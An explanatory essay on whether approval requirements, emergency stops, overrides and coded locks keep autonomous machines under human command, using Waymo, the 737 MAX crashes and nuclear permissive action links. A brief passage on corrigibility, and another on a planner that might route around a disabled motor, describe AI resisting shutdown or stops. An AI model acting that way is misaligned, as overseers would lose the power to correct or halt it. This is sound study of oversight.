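# Whether human authorisation requirements can keep autonomous machines under human command

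## What human authorisation of a machine means, and what it depends on

Human authorisation requirements are rules and design features that make certain actions of an autonomous machine depend on a person. The strictest forbid the machine to begin an action until someone approves it. Looser ones let the machine act but allow a person to intervene. Such requirements exist, or have been proposed by lawmakers, for driverless cars, uncrewed ships, robots and armed drones.

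An incident in Austin, Texas, shows what human authorisation of a machine can look like in practice. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless car run by Waymo, a US robotaxi company, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and the car stopped, as Texas law requires. Its software then prompted a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. There was no collision. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

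Waymo would not call this exchange an authorisation. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) describes what remote staff send as advice that the driving system can use or reject, and according to its *Fleet response* (2024), the system goes on using its own information while it waits for them. The difference hardly mattered in Austin, where the car stood still, a person in Michigan answered its question, and the car acted on the reply and moved off. The communication and the software worked, and a few seconds' delay made no difference because the car was stationary, but the safeguard failed because the person got a yes-or-no question wrong.

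### Approving, overriding and stopping

People use "human control" for several powers that differ partly in what happens if the person does nothing. Authorisation is approval that a person must give before the machine may begin a given action. If the person does nothing, the machine does not begin it. An override is a person's power to replace the machine's action with another while it is under way, as when an operator ashore steers a ship off the course its software has picked. If the person does nothing, the machine carries on. The same is true of an emergency stop, a control that halts dangerous motion whatever the machine's software is doing, but using it is less demanding because the person need not know what the machine should do instead.

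Halting helps only if the machine has a safe state, such as parked, anchored or landed, which it should enter when someone stops it or when it loses contact. A robot arm can usually stop in place without causing harm, but a car that stops on a level crossing could be hit by a train, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air.

Engineers, lawyers and officers mostly describe these differences in terms of a "loop", meaning a cycle of decision. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before each action of a given kind. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it acts without approval or supervision. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that these labels are less informative than they seem, because which one applies depends on where one draws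 the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver, who steers and sets the speed, is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only on it if the loop is keeping speed and distance.

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, illustrate a related problem with two imaginary weapons. Both choose their own targets within a frame that a person has set beforehand. Nobody can call off Weapon A once it has chosen a target, so the human is plainly out of the loop. Weapon B allows a veto, but the supervisor has very little time to use it. She is on the loop by definition, but Firlej and Taeihagh ask whether she controls the weapon, which can't be settled by definition.

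Approval can also come long before the act. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), by the retired US general Eric Wesley and the defence-company executive Aaron Poynton, gives the hypothetical example of a commander who releases an autonomous system for one hour, within fixed boundaries and against enemy armoured vehicles only, with abort procedures agreed in advance. This is pre-authorisation, meaning approval for a set area, time, type of target or task. Writers DiNapoli cites disagree about whether such an arrangement counts as having a human in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, in a book on AI and national security, holds that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because somebody wrote the code and chose to deploy it.

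### Five conditions

The loop vocabulary is also silent on what the person is there for. By DiNapoli's summary, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price count nine roles for a human in the loop, among them taking the blame, lending a decision legitimacy and simply keeping a job. Command over a machine needs someone who can prevent or correct what it does, and that takes five things:

1. The order reaches the machine, and nobody else can send it. A dead radio link defeats the requirement, and so does a stranger who can forge an approval.
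2. The person has time to act before the harm occurs.
3. The person has the necessary information and judges it well.
4. The machine obeys.
5. The organisation keeps the requirement in force, including when it becomes slow, expensive or embarrassing.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives another list, based on the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. To do that, a supervisor needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. The first three together make a person morally responsible, so on this account an effective supervisor is a responsible person who also intends to do the job. A stop button that does not work gives the supervisor no causal power, only what the paper calls a "pseudo-option". Self-control can be hard to maintain, because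 a task such as watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may be so dull that no normal person could concentrate on it.

That list describes the supervisor. The five conditions cover much the same ground but divide it by what an engineer or a manager would have to repair. For example, a jammed link and a machine that ignores a valid order both deprive the supervisor of causal power, but they need different repairs. The five conditions also treat the employer's conduct as a condition in its own right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) supports this by warning of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting a machine's output quickly. Rules can also allow exceptions to human control. Firlej and Taeihagh read the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons as letting officials waive the human's power to intervene in cases of "urgent military operational need".

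All five conditions must hold at once. If each held in 95 cases out of 100, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 77 (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Real emergencies are worse than this calculation suggests, because one event can break several conditions at once. After a power cut in San Francisco, a commentator at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society speculated that Waymo's cars had either lost their wireless link to the remote staff or kept the link but rejected everything the staff recommended. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) instead describes a backlog of confirmation requests, after which the company began to revise its procedure.

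### The arithmetic of time

The condition about time can be written as an inequality:

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to act < time to harm

For a machine heading towards something at constant speed, the time to harm is the distance divided by the speed. A car at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) reaches an obstacle 60 metres away in 2 seconds. A ship at 10 metres a second reaches a hazard one nautical mile (1,852 metres) away in about 185 seconds.

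The person does not get the whole budget, because the machine needs part of it to stop. A vehicle that brakes at a steady rate *a* from a speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it halts, which uses *v*/2*a* seconds of the budget. If the car brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, braking uses 30/16, or about 1.9, of its 2 seconds and leaves an eighth of a second for noticing, deciding and transmitting. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay between its cars and its remote staff at about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Either delay is longer than an eighth of a second, so the order would arrive too late even if the person needed no time to think. If the ship slows at 0.05 metres per second squared, stopping uses 100 seconds of its budget and leaves 85, which is plenty for an officer who is looking at the right screen but no use to one who is asleep.

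A person has more time to intervene when a machine moves more slowly or its sensors reach further ahead. If the machine must wait for approval before it moves, it does not approach the obstacle while the person decides. Time is then limited only where waiting itself does harm, as when a car is blocking an ambulance or a gun has to intercept an incoming rocket.

The worry about speed is older than any of these machines. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He disputed the common assumption that people can always interfere with what they have built. He granted that people can in principle understand any machine eventually, but argued that they may do so long after it has finished its task, when criticism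 no longer changes anything. By the time a driver reacts, he wrote, the car "may already have run head on into a wall". His modest evidence was checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, could beat the people who had programmed them.

Wiener also argued that a human needs to know when to intervene as well as be able to change the machine's course. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Someone who has a working stop button but cannot see what the machine is doing is in a similar position. This can happen even when the machine is slow. Wiener imagined an automated bottle factory whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

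Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who had written a checkers program of this kind at IBM, replied in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's. The passage is quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. Samuel may be right, but he does not answer the argument about time, because the bottle factory does exactly what its owner instructed.

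### Who expects the requirement to work

People now disagree mainly about which of the five conditions will fail. Many regulators assume that all five can hold. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses, and Gaube and colleagues regard such oversight as achievable if organisations assign it deliberately, train for it and design the interface around it. Some engineers would go further and build the requirement into the machine. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli proposes a permission check outside the AI system, ideally in hardware, so that an adversary who fools the AI still cannot get past the check. Before a grave action, the machine would pause for a fixed period and abort if no approval came. This design addresses obedience, and when time is short it makes the machine do nothing rather than act without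 authorisation. But it does not improve the person's judgement, so the worker in Michigan would still have answered "No".

Many human-factors and legal scholars expect the human's judgement to fail. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 policy documents that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Most of that research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Green argues that the requirement then does harm itself, by making a faulty system look safe and shifting blame onto the lowest-ranking person involved. Green studied decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, in which an official has far longer than 2 seconds. The findings therefore do not carry over directly to moving machines, though less time is unlikely to help. Sterz and colleagues read the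 research as mixed, and point to studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors. Both readings support Green's demand that an agency produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it.

Military critics also start from the tired operator but draw the opposite conclusion. Wesley and Poynton picture someone 18 hours awake and under fire, with seconds to confirm a target that the machine has already classified. They write that confirmation may become a ritual, and that a rigid rule requiring it could lead to the deaths of civilians and soldiers. Green would keep the machine out of service until someone can show that supervision works, whereas they would move the human decision earlier by pre-authorising attacks on clearly defined military targets. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that human review can be both a safeguard and a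 structural disadvantage against an enemy that skips it. The numerical evidence for this view is weak. Wesley and Poynton cite a general's recollection that a gunner could pass as battle-ready after identifying 80 per cent of vehicles on flash cards, compared with about 98.8 per cent for experimental algorithms on recognition tasks. Neither figure comes from a battlefield, where vehicles may be burning, hidden or equipped with decoys.

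Alignment theorists, who study whether advanced AI systems will pursue what people intend, question the assumption, mostly taken for granted by the other camps, that a machine will accept human control. A system that pursues a goal will usually do worse at it if someone switches it off, so a capable enough system has a reason to avoid being switched off. A disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for the machine, which the theorists call corrigibility, would have to outweigh that reason. Wiener made a similar point in 1960 by comparing machines to slaves. He wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Samuel's denial that machines have a will bears more directly on this argument than on the one about speed, but it does not refute it, because the argument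 applies to any system with a goal and enough skill in pursuing it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these disputes, and each has different limits. Accident investigators can reconstruct in detail how a safeguard failed, but they seldom write up the days when it worked, so their reports give no failure rate. A security tester who breaks into a command link proves that it is weak, but a failed attempt proves much less, because the next attacker may be better. Formal models establish what follows from their assumptions, but someone still has to show that a real machine satisfies them. Experiments on supervisors can fairly compare two warning displays, for example, but a volunteer in a simulator for an hour is a poor stand-in for an employee on a tenth night shift. Records of cars, ships and weapons in service address the question most directly, but the companies and armed forces that compile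 them also choose what to publish. Government exercises about machines that seize control can show how officials might decide under pressure, and fiction on the subject can show what people fear, but neither shows how any machine behaves.

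## Stop buttons and manual overrides: design practice and accident reports

The emergency stop is the simplest form of human control over a machine, and factory engineers have had decades to refine it. They assume that the machine's control software may be at fault, so pressing the button opens a separate electrical circuit, which cuts power to the motors without relying on that software. A US safety rule for overhead cranes, quoted in Machine Design's *Designing E-Stop Switches*, defines the switch as one that cuts off power "independent of the regular operating controls". Designers usually let the machine run only while current flows through the circuit, so a broken wire stops it just as pressing the button does.

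How the machine comes to rest is a separate choice. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the same three from the US standard NFPA 79:

- Category 0: the power to the motors goes off at once, and the machine coasts or drops onto its brakes.
- Category 1: the power stays on while the machine brakes under control, and goes off once it is at rest.
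- Category 2: the machine brakes under control and the power stays on afterwards.

An emergency stop has to be category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which brakes the machine under power and then cuts it, because a machine that still has power can start moving again. Installers of ABB's industrial robot arms can choose either, according to ManualsLib's *Safety manual for robot*. Category 1 is often quicker because the motor can brake a heavy load that would otherwise coast, but it depends on the braking parts working properly.

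The stop must also stay in effect after the person takes their hand off the button. On ABB's arms, according to the manual on ManualsLib, someone has to release the button deliberately, and doing so permits a restart but does not cause one. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* describes an accident with a robot that restarted by itself. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled that the robot could resume, and the robot struck the worker without anyone having pressed a start button.

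People who program a robot arm often have to stand within its reach, where a button on the wall is little use, so they hold an enabling switch that lets the arm move only while they keep it pressed. The older version had two positions and stopped the arm only if the person let go. But frightened people often grip harder, according to studies and anecdotes cited in the Association for Advancing Automation's *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*. The modern switch therefore has three positions and lets the arm move only in the middle one, so either letting go or squeezing hard stops it. Industrial robots built since February 2007 must use this type, according to the German accident insurers' guide, DGUV's *Industrial robots*. The arm must also move no faster than 250 millimetres a second during this work, so it travels up to 12.5 centimetres if the programmer takes half a second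 to react.

### The AutoRally car

Smaller machines often lack room for all of this. AutoRally is a one-fifth-scale research car from Georgia Tech, built for driving at the limits of tyre grip. It is about a metre long, weighs almost 22 kilograms and can reach 90 kilometres an hour. Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018) describe its three layers of protection in *AutoRally*.

The first layer is a relay on the throttle. The operator carries a radio transmitter like those sold with model cars, and one of its buttons opens the relay, which cuts the throttle signal. The relay also opens if the radio signal fails or the car loses electrical power. The second layer is another button on the transmitter, which switches the car between computer and human control. Both buttons use a separate radio link that bypasses the car's main computer and its WiFi. The third layer is a software message called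 "runstop", which makes the program that drives the motors ignore the computer's commands. Any program in the system can send it. It is the only layer that can stop all the cars together, because one button at the base station sends it to every car within radio range. Unlike the other two layers, it does not work if a car's computer has frozen.

Goldfain and colleagues say the car has no true emergency stop, which would disconnect power from the motor, steering and brakes, because such a system would have been too big, cost too much and used too much power. They report that in practice an operator can disable motion and take over without delay. This is probably good enough for a light car on a closed track, although a car that loses its throttle at 90 kilometres an hour is still travelling 25 metres a second.

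### Choosing a safe state

Cutting the power is safe only if the machine is safe without power, and many machines are not. OSHA warns that a hydraulic arm can drop on a worker when a line bursts and loses pressure. Electric arms mostly avoid this with spring-loaded brakes that close when the power is cut. A two-legged robot falls over without power because it needs constant small corrections to stay upright. A four-rotor drone also falls, and from 50 metres it hits the ground after about 3.2 seconds at roughly 110 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. A ship without engine power drifts with the wind and current, and a stopped car may block the road. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, allows for such cases. The scope published by ANSI exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

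Designers of these machines first choose a safe state and then plan how to reach it. A walking robot, for example, sits down before its power goes off. This is in effect a category 1 stop that takes seconds or minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

The drawback is that the stop is no longer independent of the control system. A category 0 stop needs nothing from the control software, whereas a drone that has to fly itself home needs almost all of it, including navigation, as well as working sensors. The harder a safe state is to reach, the more the stop depends on the system that someone is trying to stop. One compromise is a timer outside the main computer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the controlled stop has worked. This suits a robot that needs two seconds to sit down, but not an aircraft. Aircraft designers can instead provide a second, simpler controller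 whose only function is to land the aircraft, though it too needs working sensors and motors.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, incorporates rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document. It also states more explicitly how reliable each safety function must be and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intruder could cause a hazard. But it was written with robot arms in mind, and they do not fall over when they stop. A humanoid has to keep its motors working to stand still, which makes this a category 2 stop, and an emergency stop may not use category 2. An ISO working group is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

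### What European law requires

Two European laws contain duties on stopping and oversight, and as of early December 2026 neither set of duties applies yet.

Under the current text of Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), the provider of a high-risk AI system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not specify how quickly a system must stop.

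These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

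The omnibus also moved machinery out of the direct reach of Article 14, Europe's best-known legal requirement for a stop button. Machinery joins cars, trains, drones and marine equipment on a list of products that the AI Act regulates almost entirely through each sector's own rules, so Article 14 will not directly bind most machines that could run someone over. The European Commission must now write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the effect will depend on those requirements, which are not yet written.

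According to a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, an emergency stop must work in every operating mode and halt the hazard as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Manufacturers may leave it out where it would not reduce the risk, but may not use it as a substitute for guards. If the power or the communication link fails, the machine must not start unexpectedly, and a stop command already given must still take effect.

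Mobile machines that work without a driver, such as autonomous tractors, must where relevant have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor only stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. The machine must not run while the function is inactive. One clause permits these actions, including the stop, only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera. Read literally, the clause means that a supervisor relying on a camera would lose the remote stop if the camera failed, so the machine should then stop by itself.

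The regulation sets extra requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Their makers must also make it possible to record safety-related decisions and keep the records for a year. The regulation does not define the term, as the testing company Intertek (2025) notes, so it is unclear whether these requirements apply to a robot whose learning ended before it left the factory.

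### The cut-out switches of the Boeing 737 MAX

Accident reports supplement the laws and standards on what a stop should do by showing how people have used one. The best-documented cases are the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a working manual cut-out.

The fault lay in a program called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. When that sensor showed the nose pointing too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Two cockpit switches cut power to the stabiliser's motor, after which the pilots could move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

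On 28 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew "eventually observed and recognized" the movement, according to findings of the Indonesian investigation reproduced by AirInsight. They used the switches and flew on to Jakarta by hand wheel, although the procedure was to land as soon as possible. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) recounts that after landing, the captain reported the warnings that had appeared on the display, but not the nose-down movement or the use of the switches. The maintenance engineer therefore did not realise how serious the fault was. The override had saved the flight, but because nobody reported it, maintenance staff did not know there was a reason to ground the aircraft.

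The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft and met the same faults. They did not use the switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

Boeing had assumed that pilots, who did not know MCAS existed, would deal correctly with such a malfunction within three seconds. Its simulator tests had never included repeated activations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). So the pilots had a working switch and a procedure for using it, but little indication that this was the emergency it was meant for. The crew failed to follow a procedure that had worked the night before, as AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* stresses. The earlier crew's success shows that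 the task was possible, but that crew had difficulty and the next one failed, so the two flights give little support to Boeing's three-second assumption.

The second crash is harder to blame on missing information, because Boeing had told airlines about the fault and the remedy before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019. A sensor failed again, and according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report this crew did use the switches. The motor stopped, but the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it, tilted to push the nose down. The aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still at take-off thrust, and the crew could not move the hand wheel, probably because the air was pushing too hard on the tail. The flight recorder shows the electric motor working again about two and a half minutes later. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing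 all 157 people on board.

The switches stopped the motor, as their designers intended, but that did not make the aircraft safe because it was already trimmed to dive. The crew needed a practical way to undo what the machine had done, and the hand wheel was not practical at that speed.

Boeing's redesign of MCAS mostly restricts the machine instead of expecting more of the pilots. According to Boeing's statement on the Indonesian report, MCAS now turns on only if two sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

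### The case for limiting human authority

Despite these crashes, evidence from fighter jets suggests that the pilot should not always have the last word. In a hard turn, blood drains from the pilot's head, and a pilot who passes out cannot override anything. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016 it recovered the diving jet of a student pilot who had blacked out during training in Arizona. The air force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are unusually convincing, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died.

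The system takes very little authority from the pilot. It waits until the pilot has almost no time left to act, makes one short manoeuvre and hands back control. A conscious pilot can override it. Its designers ranked avoiding collisions below doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, since pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

That last feature means it would not stop a pilot who wanted to crash. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people. Air traffic controllers called repeatedly and got no answer. The captain tried to break down the door, which airlines had strengthened after the attacks of 11 September 2001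 to keep hijackers out. An alarm warned of the terrain but could not turn the aircraft. The aircraft followed Lubitz's commands throughout. He had time, information and full control, but he lacked the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues include among the requirements for effective oversight.

Boeing had already patented an anti-hijacking autopilot that could have taken control of the aircraft from him. It filed the patent in 2003 and received it in 2006. A pilot, force against the cockpit door or a signal from the ground could activate the system, which would then disconnect the cockpit controls, fly to an airport and land. Nobody on board could switch it off or reach its power source. No airline is publicly known to have flown with it.

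On Flight 9525, controllers would have had several minutes to send the signal. But a radio command could then take any airliner with this system away from its crew, and an attacker who learned to forge the command could do so without boarding. The autopilot would also have to be right. If it had used the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, the pilots could not have switched it off.

Neither side can settle this by counting deaths, because the totals depend on a few rare events. The harder problem is that a system would have to distinguish a murderous pilot from a competent one counteracting a faulty sensor, when the computer may rate both pilots' inputs as wrong. The F-16 system avoids this problem by leaving a conscious pilot in charge. A designer who also wants protection against the pilot has to give final authority to someone on the ground. Rules for uncrewed ships must similarly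 specify what a captain ashore may override.

### Machines that plan for themselves

MCAS followed a short fixed rule, so investigators could apply the rule to the recorded sensor values and see why the nose went down. The rule also had no way to bypass the cut-out switches. A machine that plans its own actions towards a goal might treat a disabled motor as an obstacle and look for another way to steer. Whether it would have reason to resist a stop is a question for formal models. These crashes provide no evidence on it, because no system on board planned in that sense.

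The findings about people and hardware apply better to learned systems. A supervisor who does not know that a function exists will be slow to stop it, however it works internally. If operators override a learned system without reporting it, the fault will stay hidden, as it did at Lion Air. It may be even harder to find, because a learned system may not repeat the fault when an engineer tests it. A stop that leaves a machine in a dangerous position will be just as unsafe when a learned system controls the machine.

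Driverless cars plan their own paths, but after the school bus incident in Austin investigators could still establish what query the car sent and how the remote worker answered. Establishing why a learned planner chose one path over another is harder, because there may be no written rule to re-run. The records that the Machinery Regulation will require should help, but they may not show why the machine made each decision.

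An engineer can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping the stop circuit outside the planner's control, if the machine is safe without power. This works least well for aircraft and walking robots, which may need the planner to reach a safe state. None of the airliners in the crashes described here carried a planner that could reject a command to land, so the official reports on those crashes contain no such case.

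## Authorisation codes and protected command links: how they work and how they have been tested

A stop button works for anyone who can reach it, which is an advantage in a factory. A command sent from a distance needs more protection, because the machine has to distinguish its operator from anyone else with a transmitter. The oldest strict solution is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

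### The lock on the weapon

Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons on its NATO allies' bases, some of them very lightly guarded. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, quotes an account of an inspection in Germany and Turkey. The inspectors saw aircraft ready on the runway with working nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When they asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb.

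On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in the hands of US forces. (The textbook chapter presents this as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, which began four months later.) The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) came with a paper by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things such a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

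1. stop a single deranged person
2. meet the legal and political requirement of US control
3. prevent unauthorised use by US or allied troops during a crisis or in combat
4. keep a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, quotes officials who wanted protection against "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

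Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably stop a lone psychotic, but that it could not fully achieve the fourth aim until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when tampered with. He added that commanders could hold the code at any level of command. In an emergency they could even release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the degree of control that existed before the lock. A permissive action link therefore lets whoever holds the code use the weapon.

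Officials have published little about the mechanism. The first versions included a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and an electromechanical lock that needed a numerical code. Designers later put the device deep inside the weapon and gave it several codes, so that headquarters could unlock one group of weapons without unlocking others. The codes grew from 4 digits to 6 and then 12. A guess at a 4-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Some later models also disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. If such a lock allowed ten tries at a 12-digit code, a thief would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of unlocking it.

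A thief without the code would try to bypass the lock, and some weapons respond to tampering by damaging their own critical parts. *Nuclear Command and Control* repeats an older assessment that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not cause a detonation without the code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes coded locks more modestly, as devices that "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. Outsiders cannot test either statement. Civilian machines rarely have armed guards, so it is better to assume that their locks would only delay an attacker.

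The code is only one of three conditions that American designers require. The president or a lawful successor must have approved the use (authorisation), the weapon must sense the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a launch (environment), and the officer in charge must unmistakably order the weapon's use (intent). According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the signal for human intent may not be stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it each time. That signal mainly guards against accidents, since lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to reproduce its pattern. It would not stop a thief who had learned the pattern, so the code is needed for that.

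### Two people and five checks

The two-person rule limits what an insider can do. At least two vetted people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a US nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Engineers sometimes build the rule into the equipment. According to Wellerstein's note *Two-man rule* (2018), the Titan II missile would launch only if two keys were turned at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to work both.

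Mathematics can enforce a similar rule. In 1979 George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found ways to split a code so that any two members of a group can rebuild it but one member alone cannot. If the code is 5, for example, the line *y* = 5 + 3*x* crosses the vertical axis at 5, and each member gets one other point on it, such as (1, 8) or (2, 11). Two members can draw the line through their points and read off the 5. One member can't work out the code, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Using a plane instead of a line means three people are needed.

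Shared control is weaker in practice than in theory because people rely on one another. If each of five checkers independently missed an error one time in ten, all five would miss it one time in 100,000. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists five checks that failed in 2007, when the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. The handlers had an out-of-date schedule, and the ground crew did not wait for them to finish. Nobody looked through the glass portholes that show whether a warhead is real. The control centre did not check the identification numbers it received, and the navigator looked only at the wing with the dummies. For 36 hours, the air force did not know where the warheads were. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist. The one-in-100,000 figure leaves out common causes like this because it applies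 only when checkers make errors independently.

### Never without an order, always when ordered

People who work on nuclear weapons speak of the "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when the president orders it and never detonate otherwise. Measures that serve one half of the rule tend to weaken the other. Keeping the codes only in Washington stops a rogue officer from firing, but it also stops a loyal officer from retaliating after an enemy has destroyed Washington. British submarines carry the arming material and a letter from the prime minister in safes on board, so the officers can fire without an outside code if they agree. US submarine crews need a code from outside. Britain has accepted a larger risk of unauthorised use to make retaliation more certain. This choice also limits how much any later safeguard in its command system, including restrictions on AI, can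 achieve.

Codes with no expiry time are also hard to revoke once sent. A president who orders a limited nuclear strike may also release codes for further strikes, in case communications fail. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, point out that those codes still work if the president then decides to stop. Couriers have to carry new codes to each missile base, where the change often takes a full day, and submarines may need weeks to reach port. In the meantime, crews could launch again without presidential approval. Blair and colleagues conclude that no system can combine flexibility in war with complete protection against unauthorised launch, and that the United States should rely less on limited strikes.

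The best-known dispute about these locks is whether the US Air Force bypassed its own. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, alleged that the air force had set the missile's code to eight zeros because it worried more about launch delays than about an unauthorised launch. When Blair asked Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks, McNamara believed they had been protecting the missiles. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon, in reply to a question from Congress, said no such code had ever been used to enable a Minuteman.

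Blair (2015) answered with the air force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code wheels on the launch panel stood at 00000000 under normal conditions. Its launch checklist includes a step for turning a switch but none for entering a different code. The code-entry step first appears in the March 1978 edition. According to an official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, the change came about because the command wanted in 1977 to let one crew member sleep on duty. This weakened the two-person rule, so the command removed the enabling code from the launch centres and had it sent with the launch order instead.

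The Pentagon's denial may be defensible on a narrow reading, if the zeros were only a resting position or did not count as a "code". *Nuclear Command and Control* also mentions a view that the zeros concerned only one of several codes. But Blair has the better evidence on the question that matters for human control, which is whether the crews had to wait for a code from outside. According to the history, they did not, because the enabling code was in the launch centre until 1977.

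### Signed orders for vehicles and robots

Permissive action links protect a few thousand weapons that rarely move without guards. A drone or a driverless car receives orders all day over radio links that anyone nearby can listen to. A secret number is not enough to protect these orders, because an eavesdropper could copy it from one order and attach it to another.

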